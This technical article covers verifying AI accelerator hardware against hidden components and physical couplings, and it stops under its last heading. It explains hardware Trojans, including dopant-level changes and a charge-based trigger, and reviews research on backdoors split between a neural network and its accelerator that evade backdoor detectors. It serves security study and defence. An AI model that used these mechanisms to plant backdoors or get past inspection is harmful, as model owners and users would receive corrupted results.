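# Verifying AI accelerator hardware against hidden components and side channels

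## How a chip is described, and what the description leaves out

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Verifying one means showing that it computes what its designers intended and does nothing else that matters. An accelerator holds a model's parameters and its users' data while it works. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible harms into lost secrecy, corrupted results and machines that stop serving requests.

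Chips are hard to verify because engineers don't design them directly as physical objects. They write code that describes behaviour, software converts the code into a list of logic gates and then into a drawing, and a factory reproduces the drawing in silicon. The finished chip has properties that appear in none of these files. Its wires store charge, its circuits draw a current that varies with the data, and somebody may have deliberately added a part (a hardware Trojan). Following one small circuit through these steps shows where such things can enter.

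### One circuit, from formula to board

Most of an accelerator's work consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. The circuit that does this is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (Gorodecky, 2026) examines a unit from an array of four. The array's designer had it made through Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many people's small designs on one shared chip. The design is very small and nothing like a data-centre accelerator, but it is convenient to study because its source code is public.

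The specification is one line of arithmetic: r = clamp(a·w + c). Here a is an input, w is a weight of the neural network, and c is the sum arriving from the neighbouring unit. All three, and the result r, are whole numbers from −128 to 127. The clamp replaces anything outside that range with the nearest limit, so 10 × 10 + 50 gives 127 instead of 150. The specification omits clocks, voltages and how long the answer may take.

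A designer then writes the RTL (register-transfer level), source code that specifies what each register, a small store of bits, holds after each clock cycle. In this unit, three registers hold a, w and c, a multiplier computes a 16-bit product, an adder adds c, and a final piece of logic clamps the sum. The RTL also contains a debug register that is not in the formula. An engineer can use JTAG, a standard test port, to read the upper byte of the unclamped sum from this register. The register has a legitimate purpose, but anyone who compared the unit only with the formula would not learn that it exists.

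Simulation checks the RTL against the specification by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Gorodecky could try all 2^24 combinations of a, w and c, about 17 million. A unit with three 32-bit inputs would have 2^96 combinations, so a simulation could test only a sample of them. On larger chips, the RTL also comes from several sources. Design teams buy ready-made blocks, called IP (for intellectual property), and *VeriLoC* (2025) describes them as being added at this stage.

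Next, a synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the design's gates and the connections between them. A gate is a handful of transistors (electrical switches) that computes one elementary function, such as AND or NOT. The program picks gates from a library of standard cells, which are reusable, ready-made drawings of single gates or storage elements. The library often comes from the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes synthesis as rewriting the code as an abstract graph, simplifying the graph, and then choosing cells. Two of Gorodecky's four units always receive c = 0, so simplification removes most of the addition from them, which leaves 9,562 square micrometres of cells where a full unit has 12,697.

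Somebody therefore has to show that the netlist still computes what the RTL did. The usual method is equivalence checking, which proves that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. Gorodecky used it to compare redesigned units with the original. The tool pairs up the registers by name and proves that the logic between them gives the same outputs for every possible register value. Gorodecky left one debug address out of the comparison because the redesigned units never compute the full sum and return status flags there instead. The exclusion is sensible and Gorodecky states it openly, but the proof covers only the outputs that somebody chose to compare.

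Engineers also add test structures. The most important are scan chains, which link the registers together so that a tester can shift values in and out. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) points out that tampering at this stage could introduce a hidden JTAG port.

Physical design turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which usually goes to the factory as a GDSII file. *OpenLayout* (2026) breaks the work into five steps: dividing up the area of the die (the piece of silicon), drawing the power grid, placing the cells, building the network that delivers the clock, and routing the wires. The wires run in stacked layers of metal, joined by vertical connections called vias.

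Between synthesis and routing, tools insert buffers to strengthen weak signals and cells to distribute the clock. *R2G* (2026), a collection of circuits captured at successive stages, tracks these changes. The area of Gorodecky's original unit grew from 12,697 square micrometres after synthesis to between 16,170 and 17,221 after routing, depending on the clock speed requested. Those figures exclude cells that perform no logic, some of which fill gaps while others steady the supply voltage.

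The layout also introduces parasitics, which are unintended capacitances, resistances and inductances that arise from its geometry. Two wires side by side form a small capacitor even if the netlist doesn't contain one. In a student project, *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier*, Biswas and Jin (2025) simulated the same multiplier before and after layout. The delay rose from 1.025 to 1.325 nanoseconds and the energy from 502 to 595 femtojoules, with no change in the logic.

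Three routine checks apply to the layout. In a design-rule check, software tests the drawing against the foundry's limits on widths, spacings and areas. In a layout-versus-schematic comparison, as *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) explains, software generates a netlist from the drawn shapes and compares it with the intended one. Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path, including the effects of parasitics, for a stated temperature and voltage. Gorodecky's original unit meets its 50 MHz clock at 25 °C and 3.3 volts, but at 125 °C and 3.0 volts neither it nor any of the redesigned units meets the clock period in any run. A circuit with provably correct logic could therefore still store a wrong answer at high temperature and low supply voltage.

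Most design houses no longer own an advanced factory, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), so they send the layout to an outside foundry. The foundry makes the masks (the plates that carry the pattern of each layer) and prints wafers from them. It also dopes the silicon, adding traces of other elements to set how each region conducts. The layout marks where the doped regions lie, but the foundry's own recipe sets the dose and depth.

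Workers cut the wafer into dies, and a production test looks for broken parts by applying electrical patterns and comparing the responses with the expected ones. Software compares the drawing with the netlist, but no routine check compares the finished silicon with the drawing. A die that responds correctly to the test patterns can therefore pass even if its shapes differ from the drawing.

Packaging connects the die to the outside world and, in a large accelerator, to memory and other dies. The board supplies power, clocks and firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names many of the companies involved. TSMC and Samsung make the wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly, testing and packaging, none of which NVIDIA does itself. The report lists suppliers "making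 changes to their products without our qualification" as a risk. NVIDIA's concern is commercial, but someone with malicious intent could also make unapproved changes.

### What a large accelerator adds

NVIDIA describes its Rubin GPU as 336 billion transistors on two dies in one package, with 224 processor blocks, 896 matrix units and up to 288 gigabytes of memory stacked twelve layers high. Each die is around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Biswas and Jin's multiplier has about 2,400 transistors, so Rubin has roughly 140 million times as many.

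The memory deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports that it contains another 2.5 trillion transistors. If that trade-press figure is right, nearly nine in ten of the transistors in the package are in memory, which NVIDIA buys from other firms. Lee and colleagues report that some security analyses of GPUs treat memory inside the package as trusted because an eavesdropper cannot easily reach the wires there. That is a fair argument about eavesdropping, but it doesn't address whether the memory supplier delivered what it promised.

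An accelerator repeats much of its circuitry and behaves more regularly than an ordinary processor. Lee and colleagues note that neural network accelerators generally follow a schedule fixed in advance, without branches that depend on the data, and run many arithmetic units in parallel. Accelerators also contain much besides arithmetic. When Gorodecky removed the arithmetic from the small array and kept the registers, the cell area fell from about 54,000 to 30,000 square micrometres, so arithmetic was about 45% of the chip. The rest was registers, test logic and control. Gorodecky expects arithmetic to take up most of the area in larger arrays. That seems right for the array itself, but a product like Rubin also has caches, memory controllers, high-speed links and a video decoder.

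Even the small teaching chip described in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl et al., 2026) has a processor core with its own instruction memory, so what the core does depends on the program loaded into it. A complete netlist of such a chip describes what it could do, but knowing what it will do also requires the firmware, which the owner or manufacturer may replace long after the chip leaves the factory.

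### Three questions in the word "verified"

An engineer who calls a chip verified may have answered any of three questions.

- Does the design match the specification?
- Does the silicon match the design?
- Does the silicon do anything else?

A multiply-accumulate unit can have three different kinds of flaw. Suppose its clamping logic returns 126 where the formula requires 127. The design is wrong, and even a flawless factory will reproduce the error in every die. If the design is right but someone at the factory swaps one cell for another, every simulation and proof remains valid for the design but does not apply to the manufactured circuit. Even if the design and silicon are both correct, the supply current may rise slightly with the number of ones in the weight w. The unit then always computes the right answer, but anyone with a current probe can learn something about the weight.

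Published work usually addresses one of these questions and takes the answers to the others for granted, which is reasonable as long as readers notice. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, examined the public RTL of NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. They simulated 31 requests to the block that receives configuration commands. The block accepted all of them and passed 30 on to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender was authorized to make the request. They limit their conclusion to that block, since a larger system might filter requests earlier. Simulating source code also cannot show whether a factory built the block as written. Dorschel and colleagues instead assume that the design is free of tampering when it leaves the design house, and study only what can happen to it afterwards.

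### Who can ask, and whom to suspect

The designer is in the best position to check a chip because it has the specification, RTL, netlist, layout and test patterns, but it lacks the foundry's recipe and may have only a partial view inside blocks bought from others. The foundry has the layout and the recipe but no particular need for the specification. A buyer or an outside inspector usually has only a manual and a finished chip. Without a netlist or layout, they cannot check whether the silicon matches the design. They can check that the chip behaves as the manual describes and look for behaviour the manual omits. Public RTL, as with NVDLA, helps only somewhat, because the layout of a product that contains the block normally stays private.

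Each party that touches the chip is also a possible adversary, and what it can see largely determines what it can alter.

| Possible adversary | What it can see | What it could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Outside design supplier | Its own block, in full | The block's function, before the designer receives it |
| Supplier of the cell library | The drawing and the logical model of every standard cell | The match between a cell's model and its contents |
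| Design tool, or someone who has tampered with it | Every file the tool reads or writes | The netlist or layout, and the result of a check |
| Factory employee, or an interceptor of the files | The layout or the masks | Selected cells or wires |
| Whole factory | Layout, masks and recipe | Almost anything, doping included |
| Packager or board assembler | Finished dies, memory and board parts | Parts and connections outside the die |
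| Owner | The running machine, for as long as they like | Voltage, cooling, firmware, attached probes |

Engineers rely on design tools to catch changes made by others, but the tools themselves could also be compromised. Hashmat and colleagues studied how an attacker could corrupt the open-source software behind these tools. They derived 717 possible attacks and rated 60 as highly feasible. Most of these are combinations generated by a classification scheme, and the team implemented three. A compromised tool could insert a change and then report that the check had passed, so it makes sense to run the check on software from a different source.

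Parties can also collude. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the designer receives a cell library that contains dormant malicious cells. The designer's tools detect nothing wrong, and the foundry replaces the dormant cells with active ones during fabrication.

Whether the owner belongs on the list depends on who wants the chip verified. A company that buys accelerators for its own models is the one that needs protection. For a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines, or an inspector who wants to know what a data centre is computing, the owner is the main suspect and has unlimited time and physical access.

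What anyone can hope to establish about a chip depends most on whether the attacker is one employee or the whole factory. Dorschel and colleagues restrict their attacker to replacing one standard cell with another from the same library, which a single person with access to the files could do while the production line ran normally. They chose this limit because, they say, no practical defence is feasible against an essentially unrestricted attacker.

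## Hidden components: what counts as one, and the hardest examples

Searching a chip for hidden components requires a definition of what counts as one. A finished chip contains many structures that no netlist mentions and that don't affect its logic, such as the cells that fill gaps in a layout, so an extra part isn't necessarily a hidden component. Counting only extra parts would also miss some of the most troublesome changes, which add none.

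A test based on intervention works better. Something in a chip's hardware is a hidden component if altering it alone would change the chip's behaviour and the description used to check the chip has no entry for it.

On this definition, whether something is hidden depends on the description. Gorodecky's debug register is hidden from a reader who has only the formula, but not from one who has the RTL. A hardware Trojan is always deliberate, but a hidden component doesn't have to be. It can arise by accident from the hardware's geometry, or it can be a feature that the manufacturer never documented.

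Hidden components fall into four kinds, and a multiply-accumulate unit could contain any of them.

| Kind | Example in the unit | What the description gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented part | A debug register that the manual omits | The netlist lists the part, but the manual doesn't |
| Added part | A gate that somebody at the factory fits into empty space | Neither the netlist nor the designer's layout contains it |
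| Altered part | A listed gate whose doping makes its output constant | The part appears, with the wrong physical properties |
| Coupling alone | Two listed wires that disturb each other | Both wires appear, but their influence on each other doesn't |

These differences determine which checks can work. A reviewer who reads the whole netlist can find an undocumented part but not a gate that the factory added later. Photographs of the silicon can reveal the added gate, but they may miss an altered part that has kept its shape. They do not reveal a coupling, because every wire is where the design put it.

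### Thompson's tone detector

The best-known coupling of this sort appeared in an experiment unrelated to security. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic the user sets by loading a configuration file. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array of cells, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

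The algorithm began with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, measured how much the average output differed between the tones, and bred the next generation from the better performers. It never used a model of how the cells were supposed to behave. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes.

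Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output and discarded everything else, which removed about half of the diagram. Next he used a program that picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and left them fixed if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 cells turned out to affect performance, including some he had discarded earlier because they had no connected path to the output.

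The effect was slight for the cells in one corner, with a few stray pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. It was severe for one cell elsewhere, even though none of its neighbours used its output. Two working signals passed through that cell to other places, so some local disturbance is plausible. Thompson suggested the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling as possible mechanisms but did not establish which was responsible.

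The configuration file lists all of these cells, so none of them is an added part. The file leaves out only their influence on their neighbours. The traced diagram, though, doesn't show the cells at all. Design software that removes logic with no path to an output would have deleted them and damaged the circuit.

The experiment also showed that altering one part of a circuit and seeing no change doesn't prove the part is irrelevant, because its effect may be too small or too rare to notice by itself. Fixing any one of the weakly influential cells changed the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program kept fixing them. Once it had fixed them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional spikes.

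Thompson's circuit is not evidence that GPUs are full of such cells. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but began to fail when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same configuration into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Commercial designers avoid this fragility by using clocks and only those arrangements in which every gate settles firmly at 0 or 1, restrictions that the evolutionary algorithm did not have. The circuit does show that a complete list of parts and connections can fail to explain what a working chip does, even when nobody has tampered with it.

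### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a similar experiment on a circuit board where programmable switches connected ten transistors. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, and half of its 20 runs came within 1% of the target. Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The printed tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that reception required.

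The definition must be restricted to things in the hardware. Otherwise the computers across the room and the building's wiring would count as components of the circuit, because they affect its behaviour. The computers are a source of input, and the hidden component is the route by which their signals enter. This route is a coupling with one end outside the device, and it runs through tracks that the board's drawings show as plain wire and a switch they show as an open connection.

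Other circuits from the same laboratory are harder to classify. Several used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. Reloading the configuration restarted the circuit whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the order left behind some initial condition, such as stored charge. That charge would presumably sit on parasitic capacitances, so this just about counts as a coupling. But an inspector would have to record the order of past events as well as the parts, and netlists don't include that order.

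A more detailed description doesn't always help. Bird and Layzell simulated the oscillators with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the physical circuits, but the simulated versions failed to oscillate, so the model was missing something. The researchers thought the programmable switches probably played an important role, but they could probe only the switches' external connections. A mismatch between a simulation and the physical circuit can show that a hidden component exists before anyone knows where it is.

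### An ordinary capacitor and an undocumented processor

The definition has to work for everyday chips as well as for curiosities like the evolved circuits, and parasitic capacitors make that difficult. Changing one changes the timing of a signal, so if the definition is read literally, every large chip contains billions of hidden components.

To make the definition useful, someone must also decide which behaviour matters and how large an alteration to consider. If the clock leaves enough time for the delay that parasitics add, the registers store the same values with or without it, so the capacitors are not hidden components for someone who cares only about stored values. They become hidden components when the clock is too fast to absorb the delay, or when one wire disturbs another strongly enough to flip a bit. They also count for anyone who includes power consumption in the chip's behaviour,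 because capacitance affects the current a circuit draws. Designers can shorten the list of hidden components by extracting the parasitics from the layout and adding them to the description, but Bird and Layzell's failed simulation is a reason not to assume that the extracted parasitics are complete.

A simpler case is a small management processor that controls an accelerator's power and start-up but is never mentioned in the buyer's manual. The buyer would consider it a hidden component, even though it is an ordinary block in the designer's netlist. Because altering the processor or its firmware could change almost everything the chip does, the buyer may reasonably worry about it more than about any capacitor, even if the manufacturer had legitimate reasons for including it.

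### Triggers, payloads and the attacker's dilemma

Deliberate hidden components, or hardware Trojans, usually have two parts. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) defines the trigger as the circuitry that waits for a particular state and the payload as the circuitry that then alters the chip's function. Attackers want a trigger that almost never fires during testing but fires readily when they want it to. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active, and others are hidden in behaviour that the specification leaves undefined.

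The need for concealment creates a dilemma. An elaborate trigger hides a Trojan from functional tests, but visual inspection or power measurements may reveal the extra logic it requires. A Trojan without a trigger can be tiny, but it is always on, so analysis of the chip's behaviour may catch it. Becker's group escaped the dilemma with a small, permanent change whose effects look normal. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) set out to escape it and did so with a trigger that needs hardly any circuitry.

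### Changing the silicon without changing its shape

A transistor works only if each region of its silicon has the right type of doping, which determines whether the region conducts through negative or positive charge carriers. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014, first presented in 2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that a factory could change the doping of existing transistors so that a circuit ignored its input and always gave the same output. This is a clear case of an altered part, because the metal wires and other visible shapes stay exactly as the designer drew them.

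Their main target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts one 128-bit internal number with another, so an outsider has one chance in 2^128 of guessing an output. The Trojan holds most of the 256 internal bits constant. In the version Becker and colleagues tested, only 32 bits still varied, so an attacker who knew the constants would have one chance in 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, which is few enough possibilities for a computer to try. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness from NIST, the US standards institute, because encryption turns even slightly different inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

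The generator also tests itself whenever it powers up by processing known inputs and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. Many wrong results have the same checksum as the right ones, so an attacker who knows the inputs can search for constants that make the generator produce one of these results. This search takes about two billion simulated attempts on average, which is feasible. Intel had left scan chains and test ports out of the generator so that attackers couldn't use them to reach its secrets, but this left the self-test as the main functional check on the manufactured circuit.

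*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes two repairs to the self-test. Either the owner programs a secret key into the chip after manufacture, which changes the test inputs, or a remote system supplies different inputs for each test. In both cases the factory cannot calculate the checksum in advance, so a generator whose doping it had altered would very probably fail the self-test.

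That repair would do nothing against the second Trojan that Becker and colleagues designed. This Trojan makes an encryption circuit's power consumption depend on secret data but leaves its outputs correct, so no functional test can find it. In noise-free simulations, the Trojan's owner could pick out the correct key with a correlation of over 0.99. Becker and colleagues simulated both designs but manufactured neither.

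They also argued that microscopy could not realistically find the altered doping, and that nobody could certify a reference chip without such an inspection. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) tested the claim about microscopy in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, using a purpose-built chip whose circuits differed in their doping. They removed the chip's layers down to the contacts, the small connections between the transistors and the wiring above. Under a scanning electron microscope, the contacts differed in brightness depending on the doping beneath them, which was enough to distinguish all four combinations of doping type and surrounding silicon. A focused ion beam gave only partial results, but these were still sufficient for detection.

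Sugawara and colleagues disproved the claim that the doping is invisible, but a weaker form of the argument that detecting it is impractical still holds. Becker and colleagues had already allowed that a dedicated setup might identify the doping, but doubted that anyone could do it across millions of small transistors. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that the contact layer requires at most 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Dubrova and colleagues, who knew of this result, still called detection in a large modern design extremely difficult. The inspection also destroys the chip, so it provides direct evidence only about that chip.

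Someone who examines the contacts can, at least in principle, see changed doping. Dorschel and colleagues exploit a related weakness by replacing one standard cell with another that looks the same under a microscope but computes something different.

### A trigger that stores charge

The Trojan that Yang and colleagues built adds only two cells, a capacitor and a logic gate, according to Trippel and colleagues. The capacitor gathers a little charge each time a chosen signal changes value. Ordinary programs rarely switch this signal, but an attacker's program can switch it often enough to build up the charge. The payload then gives that program supervisor privileges, which normally belong to the operating system.

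Each usual check misses the Trojan for a different reason. The factory inserts it into empty space in the layout, so the RTL and netlist that the designer verified do not contain it. Tests on the finished chip are unlikely to produce the unusual run of switching that fires the trigger. Power measurements would have to pick out two cells among everything else on the chip. Even a tester who had the altered netlist might miss the Trojan by treating the circuit as purely digital, because a digital model doesn't represent the gradual, analog build-up of charge.

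Yang and colleagues manufactured a processor containing the Trojan and studied its behaviour across many chips and under changing conditions. Their tests provide much stronger evidence than a simulation, although they used an ordinary processor, not an accelerator. In principle, comparing the silicon with the layout in enough detail should reveal two extra cells. Trippel and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every die that thoroughly and instead propose making Trojans harder to insert.

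Chip layouts typically fill only 60–80% of the space available for cells because the wires need room, so a factory can nearly always fit two more cells. But a small Trojan still has to reach something important, so Trippel and colleagues propose surrounding security-critical wires with guard wires that an attacker would have to move or cut. They report an overhead of about 1% and found, using software to assess layouts, that the guards blocked the attack. The method protects only the wires the designer chooses to guard. In a processor, the privilege setting is an obvious candidate. An accelerator may be harder to protect this way, since an attacker could corrupt its results at many points along the arithmetic.

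### Backdoors split between a model and its accelerator

Attacks on accelerators raise a problem that the processor attacks did not. An attacker who wants a neural network to make one specific mistake has to know something about the network, but the network usually doesn't exist when the factory makes the chip. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues solved this in *Evil from Within*, presented in 2024, by making the Trojan programmable.

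The Trojan begins as a dormant circuit inside the accelerator. After a customer has installed the accelerator, the attacker obtains a copy of the model and works out a small set of parameter changes that would create a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong answer whenever an input contains a chosen pattern. The attacker then loads those changes into the Trojan. As the model's parameters stream into the accelerator, the Trojan detects the targeted ones and replaces them with the attacker's values. It does not alter other models.

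Warnecke and colleagues put this circuit into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design, and used it to make a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as right-of-way signs when a pattern covered 6.25% of the image. They changed 30 parameters, or 0.069% of the total. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% and added no running time. Xilinx supplies the DPU as a design for its FPGAs, so the demonstration used configurable hardware rather than a custom-made chip.

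To a buyer who has only a manual, this Trojan is an undocumented part. The owner can't find it by checking the model file, because only the copy inside the accelerator changes. Warnecke and colleagues also assume that a designer or outside supplier may have inserted the Trojan, in which case every chip of that type contains it and there is no clean one to compare with. A formal proof doesn't help if the attacker carries it out. They conclude that the only remaining option is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions, which is difficult.

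The attack is hard to carry out, though, because someone must tamper with the design, and someone must later gain access to the machine, extract the model and program the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could do this. If 30 parameters are 0.069% of the total, the classifier has only about 43,000, whereas large language models have billions. The Trojan can store only a few replacement values, and we can't tell from an experiment on a small classifier whether a few would be enough to plant a useful backdoor in a large language model.

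*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the backdoor differently. The attacker adjusts the model so that up to three neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a chosen pattern. The model alone still classifies the image correctly. A small circuit in the accelerator monitors a few bits of those values and, when it detects the signal, triggers a second circuit that raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. Testing the model on clean hardware therefore reveals nothing wrong, and a clean model is unlikely to trigger the backdoor when used to test the hardware.

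The simplest version of the backdoor succeeded on every triggered image in tests with handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, versions that used several neurons succeeded in roughly 95% of cases, while the altered model without the malicious hardware misclassified fewer than 1% of the triggered images. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two programs designed to find backdoored models, didn't flag the altered model because they look for patterns that cause a misclassification, and the model alone rarely misclassifies triggered images.

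The evidence for concealment in hardware is weaker. Amgain and colleagues describe their Trojan as undetectable, with an overhead as low as 0.01%, but they didn't run any hardware detection tests, arguing that these would be impractical. Help Net Security reports that the area figures come from synthesis for a 45-nanometre process, which produces a netlist and an estimate without manufacturing a chip. The added area reached about 0.1% on some designs, and the added power reached a few percent on one.

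As a rough limit, Becker and colleagues say that power and similar measurements can typically detect Trojans as small as 0.1% to 0.01% of the size of the design. HAMLOCK's reported area falls within that range, and the 0.24% reported by Warnecke and colleagues is above it, so neither Trojan is obviously too small to measure. But the limit is old and assumes that the tester has a clean reference chip. Percentages from small accelerators also make a Trojan look more conspicuous than it would be in a data-centre GPU, where the same gates would be a far smaller share of the design.

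Amgain and colleagues study custom chips for phones, cars and similar devices, and exclude GPUs. On a custom chip built around one network, the attacker can watch for the chosen neurons in a fixed place. On a GPU, the software determines where and when each value appears, so the attacker would need some way to find those neurons' values. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to extend to language models on custom accelerators and FPGAs, and that his group is working on it.

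### Whether anyone has found one in a commercial chip

The public record of hardware Trojans outside laboratories is thin and disputed. In 2014, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported one in practice. A year later, Dubrova and colleagues mentioned claims about malicious circuits in personal computers and deliberately weakened random number generators, but said the claims were unconfirmed. Amgain and colleagues, by contrast, refer to documented silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure boot modules.

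Part of the disagreement may be over definitions. An undocumented function that lets an outsider bypass a chip's security is a hidden component. Calling it a Trojan requires evidence that somebody deliberately added and concealed it, but a forgotten test feature can look much the same from outside.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. Amgain and colleagues, who have good reason to cite one, acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a Trojan triggered by an attacker's signal produces no symptoms until the signal arrives.

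## Physical couplings that change a computation

Every large chip contains physical couplings, even if nobody has tampered with it. Designers try to keep them too weak to matter.

A coupling acts as an input missing from the netlist. Gorodecky's multiply-accumulate unit has three listed inputs, but the manufactured unit's result can also depend on its supply voltage, temperature and the signals on nearby wires. The contents of a memory cell can depend on which other cells a program used a few milliseconds earlier. Designers leave margins so that these extra inputs normally don't change the stored values, but a coupling changes the computation when its effect exceeds the margin.

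### Crosstalk between wires

The capacitance between two neighbouring wires increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them (Li, 2025, *Crosstalk*, University of Pennsylvania lecture). When the voltage on one wire changes, this capacitance pulls the voltage on the other in the same direction. Engineers call the switching wire the aggressor and the disturbed wire the victim.

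The effect is easiest to calculate when no gate is driving the victim, so its charge has nowhere to go. Let V be the change in the aggressor's voltage and ΔV the resulting change in the victim's. Cc is the capacitance between the two wires, and Cg is the capacitance between the victim and everything around it that stays at a fixed voltage. Any current that flows in through Cc must flow out into Cg, so over the whole transition the charges match:

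Cc · (V − ΔV) = Cg · ΔV

Rearranging gives

ΔV = V · Cc / (Cc + Cg)

If the aggressor rises by 0.75 volts and 30% of the victim's total capacitance is to the aggressor, the victim rises by 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 volts. If a second neighbour accounts for another 30% and switches at the same moment, the disturbance doubles to 0.45 volts.

Tang and Friedman note that a circuit may malfunction if the disturbance exceeds the threshold voltage of the next gate, the level at which its transistors switch on. A smaller disturbance can still do some harm. According to UT Austin's *EE382M-8 Class Notes* (2017), a transistor below its threshold still passes a little current, which changes tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts. A disturbance of 0.225 volts could therefore increase this leakage roughly 180- to 650-fold without switching the transistor on. The leakage is initially tiny, but it matters in a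 circuit that stores a value as charge.

Most wires in ordinary logic have a gate that drives them and pulls them back to their proper voltage after a disturbance. This recovery has a time constant of R(Cc + Cg), where R is the resistance of the victim's driver. Li's example uses a resistance of 1,000 ohms and capacitances of 10 and 20 picofarads, which gives 30 nanoseconds. Wires on a chip have far smaller capacitances and recover much faster. If the aggressor switches slowly compared with this recovery, the victim's voltage barely changes.

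Ordinary logic eventually settles to the right value, so the main danger is that it settles too late. If two neighbouring wires switch in the same direction, the voltage between them doesn't change and the capacitance between them has no effect. If they switch in opposite directions, the voltage between them changes by twice as much as it would if only one switched, so the effective capacitance doubles. For a wire with 30 units of capacitance to its neighbour and 70 to everything else, the driver has to charge the equivalent of 70 units if the neighbour switches the same way, 100 if it stays still, and 130 if it switches the opposite way. The same transition can therefore take nearly twice as long in the worst case as in the best. A multiply-accumulate unit with too little timing margin could multiply the same two numbers correctly or incorrectly depending on which numbers the unit beside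 it is processing.

Circuits that rely on stored charge tolerate disturbances less well. Dynamic logic, a fast circuit style that holds values on undriven wires for part of each clock cycle, cannot recover from a disturbance within that cycle. Li adds that memories can also produce wrong results.

### Shared power and heat

Gates also affect each other through the wires that supply their power. These wires have resistance and inductance, two of the parasitics covered in Jacob (2004), *Some Parasitics & How to Deal with Them*, a University of Maryland lecture. Resistance lowers the voltage in proportion to the current, and inductance lowers it in proportion to how quickly the current rises:

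voltage droop = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

Here I is the current, R the resistance, L the inductance and dI/dt the rate at which the current changes. For example, a current of 1,000 amperes flowing through a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts, or about 7% of a 0.75-volt supply. If the current then rose by 100 amperes in 10 nanoseconds, an inductance of 5 picohenries would lower the voltage by another 0.05 volts during the rise.

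Accelerators are prone to sudden rises in current because many arithmetic units can start work together after waiting for data. These rises lower the supply voltage, which makes gates switch more slowly. A burst of multiplication in one area could therefore make a register elsewhere store a value before it is ready, even if the netlist contains no connection between the two areas. Designers reduce the problem by keeping supply wires short and adding bypass capacitors, which hold a reserve of charge close to the gates.

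Heat acts more slowly, because a busy block warms the silicon around it and stays warm for a while after it stops. The timing of one program can therefore depend on what ran before it. Heat also increases leakage, which affects memory cells as well as logic. Gorodecky's unit failed to meet its 50 MHz clock at high temperature and low voltage, and a demanding workload can heat a chip and lower its voltage at the same time.

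### Looking for couplings before manufacture

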